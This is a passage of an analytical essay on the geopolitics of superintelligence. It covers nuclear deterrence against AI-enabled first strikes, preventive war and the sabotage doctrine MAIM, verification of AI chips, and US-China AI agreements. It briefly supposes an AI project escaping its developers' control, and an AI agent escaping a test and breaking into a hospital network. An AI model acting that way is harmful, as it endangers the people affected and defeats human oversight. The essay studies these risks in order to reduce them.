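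An attacker would struggle to learn which case it faced, since it cannot rehearse the attack on the real target. If it thought the two equally likely, it would have about a 50 per cent chance of complete success, and failure might leave all 60 launchers intact. Fearon stresses that a first strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and he doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds. He also cites Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that missing information and deliberate deception can make finding the launchers too hard for any computer.

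A defence against nuclear missiles has to be nearly perfect. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its partners reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of some 300 drones and missiles. If the three or so that got through had carried nuclear warheads, Israel might have lost three cities.

Fearon mostly treats a disarming strike and a missile shield separately, but they would be more dangerous together. In the example with independent attempts, suppose the attacker can also intercept 90 per cent of the surviving missiles. Each launcher then has only a 0.5 per cent chance of landing a missile, and there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the 60 does. If decoys reduced the interception rate to 50 per cent, that chance would drop to 22 per cent. So the defender can undo much of the attacker's progress, but it has to keep working at it.

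Many people worry most about attacks on the command system, because these would need little new hardware and a single success could cut off every launcher at once. Fearon replies that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side restored contact. He expects that engineers could make the communications very hard to penetrate, but he doesn't demonstrate this. He also admits he has no answer if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders.

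Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans speculating about what advanced AI could do may be like gorillas pondering how people might defeat them. Fearon replies that if AI could do anything, no policy would make sense, so it is more useful to look for limits on what it could do. For example, if a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, no AI, however intelligent, could predict the choice before the order goes out.

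Fearon's argument is strongest for a state that has already spread out and hidden its forces. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it has more to fear from a sudden American advance, and it would need time to add submarines or decoys. But an attacker would also need time to build sensors and interceptors, and a defender can usually disconnect a computer faster than an attacker can build a missile shield.

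### Could a lead of months become decisive?

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. The American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that even a lead of months might be enough.

The United States could turn a lead of months into one of decades only if research became much faster. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe how this might happen through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and better systems build still better ones. If all military research ran at ten times its present speed, a lead of eight months would be worth almost seven years of progress at today's pace. For the same lead to be worth 20 years, research would have to run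 at 30 times its present speed.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds to a more than tenfold acceleration within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. These are opinions about something nobody has seen. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a recursion may have begun, because AI agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. However, people still direct that work, and writing code is only one part of research.

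China could narrow an American lead in AI through theft. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, judged in April 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Aschenbrenner agrees, and wants much tighter security for that reason. A stolen model would let China match the quality of American AI, but with a seventh of America's computing power, China could run fewer copies.

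Production is the slowest step in turning a lead in AI into military power. Fearon notes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, supplies, trained crews and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. A state with a lead of months would therefore gain first in hacking and intelligence analysis, which can run on existing computers.

A short lead in AI would be decisive only if research sped up enormously, the leader prevented theft, and the new weapons needed very little manufacturing. All three are possible, but nobody has shown that they would happen together.

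### Why a declining state might attack

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Bargaining may fail to prevent such a war because no authority can make a rising state keep a promise not to exploit its future strength. James Fearon explained this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

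Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and each would suffer losses of 10 in a war. A would have a 70 per cent chance of winning today, but expects B's growth to reduce this to 30 per cent next year. Fighting now is worth 60 to A (70 minus 10). If A waits, B will demand a division that reflects its new strength and leaves A with about 30.

Both states would prefer a permanent division that gave A 65 and B 35 to a war now, which would leave B with only 20. But next year B could demand a new division, and A would be too weak to refuse. A therefore attacks, even if it has no hostility toward B and B intends to keep its word.

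Whether A attacks depends partly on how far and how fast its chance of winning would fall. If it fell only to 65 per cent, waiting would be worth about 65 and A would not attack. If the fall to 30 per cent took forty years, A would keep a large share in the meantime and have less to gain from fighting. An intelligence recursion is alarming because it might cause a large shift in power quickly.

Nuclear weapons make war more destructive. If the damage to each side were 80, fighting now would be worth −10 to A, so A would wait. A government might still attack if it feared losing its independence, not just a territory. Suppose it values being dominated at −100 and thinks a war that did it 80 in damage would certainly prevent this. War is then the better choice only if domination is otherwise more than 80 per cent likely.

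Sabotage requires much less certainty. Suppose it brings a direct loss of 5 and a 10 per cent risk of causing that war, for an average loss of 13. If it halves the risk of domination, it is worthwhile when that risk would otherwise be above 26 per cent. A state that took superintelligence seriously would probably try sabotage long before it considered open war.

### The debate over China's bomb

The United States considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would dominate its region. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting together against the programme, but Khrushchev was not interested.

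A State Department study in April 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power, and that the drawbacks of an attack would outweigh its benefits. On 15 September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

American intelligence analysts had got important details wrong. In August they had thought a test before the end of the year unlikely. They had also expected China to use plutonium, but the bomb contained enriched uranium. An American strike aimed mainly at plutonium production could have missed the uranium.

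The United States held back even though it had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. The best-known attacks on nuclear programmes since then, against Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, also hit states without nuclear weapons. Attacking American or Chinese data centres would be much riskier, because both countries have them. But Johnson's advisers were willing to wait partly because they expected the Chinese bomb to change little. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage would find it harder to wait.

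### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state starts a project that might let it dominate the others or might escape its control, its rivals disrupt the project before it succeeds. Because every state expects this, none makes an open bid for dominance.

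The rivals would begin with covert interference and move to more open and damaging attacks only if the project continued. To prevent misunderstandings, they would discuss in advance which projects they consider intolerable. They would also build data centres far from cities and give each other some means of checking what happens inside.

Despite its name, MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, which mainly threatens to punish a rival after it attacks. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before its rival has attacked anyone, mainly by making the rival's AI project fail. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

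Hendrycks and colleagues claim both that states already have reasons to behave this way and that they should preserve the arrangement. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, separates these claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He divides the prediction into three steps:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent likely).
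2. If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack (60 per cent).
3. If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them greatly alter the result. If each step were 80 per cent likely, the result would be 51 per cent.

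### Red lines and hidden progress

Launching a nuclear missile clearly crosses a line. Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no such line, so a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion.

David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this would be too late. He argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI's share of research will probably rise smoothly, and that a recursion might outrun any response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections leave months or years to respond. They add that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. For example, rivals have not shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly how much damage would provoke a nuclear response.

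A vague threat does deter some actions, such as an attack on a power grid, but a grid's collapse is unmistakable. AI companies already use AI in their research for ordinary commercial reasons, and it would be hard to tell when that became a bid for dominance.

A rival would also have to know what the leading state was developing. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are hard to hide, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that intelligence agencies will spy on these companies anyway. But a rival cannot tell what a data centre is training by looking at it from outside, and even the developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do.

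Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis therefore prefers red lines that outsiders can observe earlier, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. These red lines would be easier to monitor, but they would delay the benefits of advanced AI.

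### Delay and escalation

Sabotage might slow a project without stopping it. A developer can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides, but he had not seen it halt AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

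Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI hardware supply chains are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. They also think that protecting a project against every kind of attack would slow it considerably.

How much a state gains by delaying a rival's AI project depends on its own AI industry. China could nearly catch up during a six-month delay to the American project. Russia has no comparable AI industry, so the same delay would only postpone what it feared. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a country like Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

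Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their reasoning that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. If a project costs 5 and success is worth 100, a state with nothing else to lose should try even with only a 6 per cent chance of getting past the saboteurs.

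Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. It can discourage states from using the most dangerous methods, and a state that continues despite repeated warnings reveals its intentions. But to fully deter such a state, its rivals would probably have to threaten something besides the AI project. MIRI warns that this would turn MAIM into a threat of punishment, with a higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

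Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues, citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless activity. But they add that either might take the risk if the other's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

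Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these complaints are really about the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack each other with or without MAIM. They are right about the temptation, but a government that has prepared to sabotage its rivals, and come to see sabotage as legitimate, may act sooner on a false alarm.

Sabotage also works poorly as a warning when it is anonymous. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, but also that early attacks show a rival it has crossed a line. The rival might put an anonymous failure down to a software bug, or blame the wrong country.

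Karl Mueller, whose chapter appears alongside Fearon's, emphasises that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Even if Fearon is right about nuclear retaliation, a government that does not share his confidence could attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), he and David Frelinger propose using resilience to reduce fear of a rival's advances, since a state that expects to withstand them has less reason to strike first. Michael Mazarr also recommends resilience, together with mutual restraint, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

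Making nuclear forces resilient fits well with MAIM, since a state that is sure it can retaliate can safely wait. The two approaches conflict over data centres. Frelinger and Mueller want the AI industry to be harder to disrupt, while Hendrycks and colleagues want the largest projects to remain vulnerable, because rivals that could no longer sabotage them might resort to something worse.

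## Can rivals restrain each other without a world government?

Rivals can also agree to hold back instead of sabotaging each other. No court would enforce the agreement, so each side will keep it only if it expects to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. That depends on how long the two expect to deal with each other and how soon each would notice the other cheating.

### Cooperation without an enforcer

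In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described a tournament in which computer programs written by game theorists played the prisoner's dilemma against each other 200 times in a row. One of the simplest programs, tit for tat, won. It cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the result and invited new entries, and tit for tat won again against more than 60 of them. It never outscored an opponent in a single match, because it never defected first, but it did well overall by cooperating with every program that cooperated in return.

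In the earlier example of two governments, each got 5 by racing while its rival held back, 4 if both held back, and 1 if both raced. A government that cheats therefore gains 1 now. If its rival then races for good, the cheater loses 3 in every later round. Suppose that a government values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before. Its later losses are worth

3*d* + 3*d*² + 3*d*³ + … = 3*d* ÷ (1 − *d*),

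which equals the gain of 1 when *d* is ¼. Restraint can therefore hold if each side values the next round at one quarter or more of the present one.

Such restraint requires little patience and no goodwill, but both sides must expect the game to continue. If they knew which round was the last, neither would have a reason to hold back in it. Because each would expect the other to cheat in that round whatever happened, neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

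In *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Kenneth Oye suggested that governments split a large bargain into many small steps, so that a cheater gains little at each step and has more to lose later. The institutions Keohane describes help similarly by tying one bargain to the next.

The United States and the Soviet Union restrained each other's missile defences. In 1972 they signed a treaty limiting each side to two interceptor sites, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. It helped that a national missile shield needs huge radars that take years to build, so each side could expect to see a violation long before it mattered.

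### What breaks the repeated game

The threshold is one quarter only if the rival notices cheating at once and can still respond. Suppose instead that cheating has a probability *w* of winning the race for good, which would be worth 5 to the winner in every later round. Restraint then holds only if *d* × (1 − *w*) is at least ¼. If the rival always responds eventually but takes *k* rounds to notice, restraint holds only if *d*ᵏ is at least ¼.

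| What happens when a government cheats | How much each side must value the next round |
|---|---|
| The rival notices after one round and races | 25% of the present one |
| The rival notices only after six rounds | 79% |
| The cheater has a 50% chance of winning for good | 50% |
| The cheater has a 75% chance or more of winning for good | No amount is enough |

If superintelligence would give its first owner permanent control, the threat of later retaliation would do little to restrain rivals, because the loser would never get a chance to punish the winner. But if a lead of months takes years to become military power, the other side has time to catch up or retaliate, and that threat can still restrain them both.

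A state can break an arms agreement without being caught if nobody checks. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. It then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. Russia admitted this only in 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin.

### Why inspection is hard to agree on

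Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rival states often reject arms agreements that would save both sides money because they cannot safely verify compliance. Inspections thorough enough to confirm that a state is complying may also reveal enough to help a rival attack it. If no level of access would reassure the rival without leaving the inspected state vulnerable, both keep arming.

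One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors needed access to sites run by Saddam Hussein's security services because these services were hiding weapons programmes. They also protected him from a coup or an air strike. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the services.

Careful design can ease this trade-off. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, let inspectors count the warheads on a missile after the host country had covered them. The inspectors learned the number of warheads without seeing how they worked.

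AI data centres pose a similar problem. An inspector with full access could check whether a company was training a forbidden model, but could also steal the model or find out how to disable the site. A government that feared sabotage would be especially reluctant to let in a rival's inspectors.

### Can chips be counted like missiles?

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A large Soviet missile weighed about 200 tonnes and stood in a silo that satellites could photograph. AI chips are harder to track because the world has millions of them and a smuggler can carry several in a suitcase.

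Outsiders already have trouble counting AI chips. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number smuggled into China is more than 600 times the number DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, although today's leading models need many more than V3 did.

Chips are easier to count at the factory and in the data centre than in between. Because so few companies make the leading chips and their memory, inspectors could begin at a small number of factories. They would also need access to SMIC and Huawei's other suppliers in China. Large data centres use too much electricity to hide easily, though a government could spread its chips across many small sites, with some loss of speed.

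Unlike a count of missiles, a perfect count of chips would also become less useful as developers learned to do more with each chip. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need only an eighth as many chips after two years to reach the same performance. The two governments would therefore have to negotiate lower limits on chips regularly.

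### Registries, logs and locks

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international body to keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. No such register exists. Companies have built some of the pieces, such as Nvidia's software that can estimate which country a chip is in, but customers choose whether to install it.

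A register would not show what the chips were computing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The owner would later give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat a small part of the run to check that the result matched the snapshots. If the owner had secretly trained something else, the snapshots would not fit the record. The two governments would first have to agree on a secure place for this work, because the record contains the owner's secrets.

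Aarne and Petrie want to build the checks into the hardware. Each AI chip would have a second processor beside it, in a sealed case that disabled the device if anyone opened it. This processor could confirm facts about what the chip had done without revealing the model, much as the covers let inspectors count warheads. It could also block calculations that broke an agreed rule.

Each government would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side make its own version of the processor and that every device contain both, locking if the two processors give different results. China's internet regulator raised a similar concern in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip. American lawmakers had earlier proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

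Inspectors would also thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, their chance of finding at least one of *n* tampered devices would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 99 per cent for 5,000 tampered devices, 63 per cent for 1,000 and 10 per cent for 100. Testing would therefore deter a government from secretly building a huge data centre. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model, so testing would do much less to prevent model theft.

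The guarantee processor is still a proposal, and the millions of chips already in data centres do not have one. Governments would have to register those chips or wait for them to wear out. For now, the United States and China could start with satellite monitoring and declarations of large data centres, which would reveal only the largest violations.

### What one state can do alone

A state can try to reassure its rivals without a treaty. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They argue that such assurance would serve American interests by making a preventive attack less likely.

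They describe two kinds of measure. A costly signal is an action that would harm a government with aggressive plans, such as a public promise that it would suffer for breaking. A "foreclosure guarantee" would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to do what its rivals fear. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behaviour. They consider some of the more effective options speculative because the technology needed for them does not exist.

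A promise is easiest to believe when breaking it would do the promiser more harm than good. Patell and Guest acknowledge that AI could change that balance, because a country that dominated the world would have little reason to fear for its reputation. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. And the president who made the promise might leave office before it was tested, or might change once world domination was within reach.

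They are more hopeful when the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose China thought there was a 60 per cent chance that superintelligence could give one state control over the others, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 70 per cent chance that it would then use it against China. Multiplying these gives a risk of 29 per cent, which is above the 26 per cent at which sabotage became worthwhile in the earlier example. If American restraint reduced the last figure from 70 to 50 per cent, the risk would fall to 21 per cent, and China would do better to wait. American promises could therefore prevent an attack without being fully convincing.

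### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, and the White House announced that both had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary echoed this. According to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China had not made such a statement before.

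The promise did not require either government to give up anything it was known to want. Neither can check that the other complies, because a satellite cannot show whether an officer or a program makes the decision in a command bunker. But a government that fears a false alarm has its own reasons to keep a person in charge, so this promise may need less checking than a limit on chips would.

Trump and Xi went further in Washington in September 2026. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and an agreement to establish a channel for incidents. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two results but uses the term "artificial intelligence". The White House said the leaders had agreed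 to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

The incident channel has a better chance of working than an arms limit, because neither side wants an accidental war. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Beijing could mistake this for an attack, so Washington would gain by explaining quickly. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that each government must still require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on which ones to pass on.

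A communication channel between rivals also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue now existed and that the two countries were establishing a channel. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Eight days later, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of the channel were still unsettled.

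In a television interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the same interview, in which he also said, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

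The first version would seem to rule out a drone that chose its own target, while the second would allow thousands of such drones once a general had ordered the operation. Even the first version leaves open how much a person must do, since an officer who approves a computer's targets every few seconds is also involved.

The Chinese account of the meeting is broader and vaguer. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The quoted passage does not mention military decisions, and it describes what Xi proposed rather than what both leaders accepted. Until the two governments publish the same text, it is safer to treat the military pledge as Bessent's account of what the leaders agreed.

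The leaders did publish a declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. It reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) adds that the three countries agreed to discuss ways to reduce nuclear risks. But the Chinese state-run newspaper called three-way arms negotiations unfair and unrealistic while China's arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'.

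None of these statements is a treaty, and none limits how many chips either country may own or how powerful a model it may train. Outsiders can check whether the talks take place, but not whether the governments keep their promises about human control. Each government will learn whether the other responds on the channel. Bessent said the agreement would not affect competition over AI, and Trump said after the trip, "Whoever wins SI wins."

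### Proposals to replace anarchy

Every agreement between states can fail if one of them leaves. Some people have therefore proposed giving an international authority direct control over the most dangerous technology.

The United States came closest to this in 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an international agency that would own the world's uranium mines and run its dangerous nuclear plants. Peaceful nuclear work would continue under the agency. A state that opened its own uranium mine would reveal its intentions long before it had a bomb.

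Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added a rule that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order: states would first ban and destroy all atomic weapons, then discuss controls. It also refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet support.

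The order of the steps mattered because each side would have been exposed during the transition. The American proposal would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs. American war planners knew so little about Soviet industry that they relied partly on captured German aerial photographs, so the inspectors might have shown them what to bomb. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have given up its atomic advantage without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb, which it was. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would probably have made agreement difficult even if the two sides had trusted each other more in 1946.

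Proposals to limit AI face the same transition problem, and the leading country has the most to give up. In November 2025, MIRI published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The 100-billion-parameter model in the first section would need six times that many. The United States and China would have to stop their leading companies from training new models of the usual size, and each would need to be confident that the other had done so.

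China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States would not permit any "globalist" AI regulation. A UN body could set standards and share research without American support, but the Security Council could not enforce that body's rules against the United States or China while both have vetoes.

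Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that a world state would eventually replace anarchy among states, probably within 100 to 200 years. He thought that increasingly destructive weapons would make war intolerable, and that people and states would keep struggling until others recognised them as equals, which only a world state could guarantee. He did not think a despotic world empire would last, because the people it refused to recognise would resist. AI weakens this last argument, because a ruler who could watch everyone and use machines as soldiers would depend less on people's consent, and no outside state would be left to shelter opponents.

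In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney also thought that nuclear weapons had made anarchy too dangerous, but he feared a world state with a monopoly on force too. He preferred a union whose members bind each other so that no member or central ruler can use the most dangerous weapons alone. A chip that locks unless both sides' processors authorize its use would apply a similar principle to computing power. Deudney's main historical model was the early United States, whose states kept their own militias and gave the central government limited powers. That union broke down in 1861, in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.
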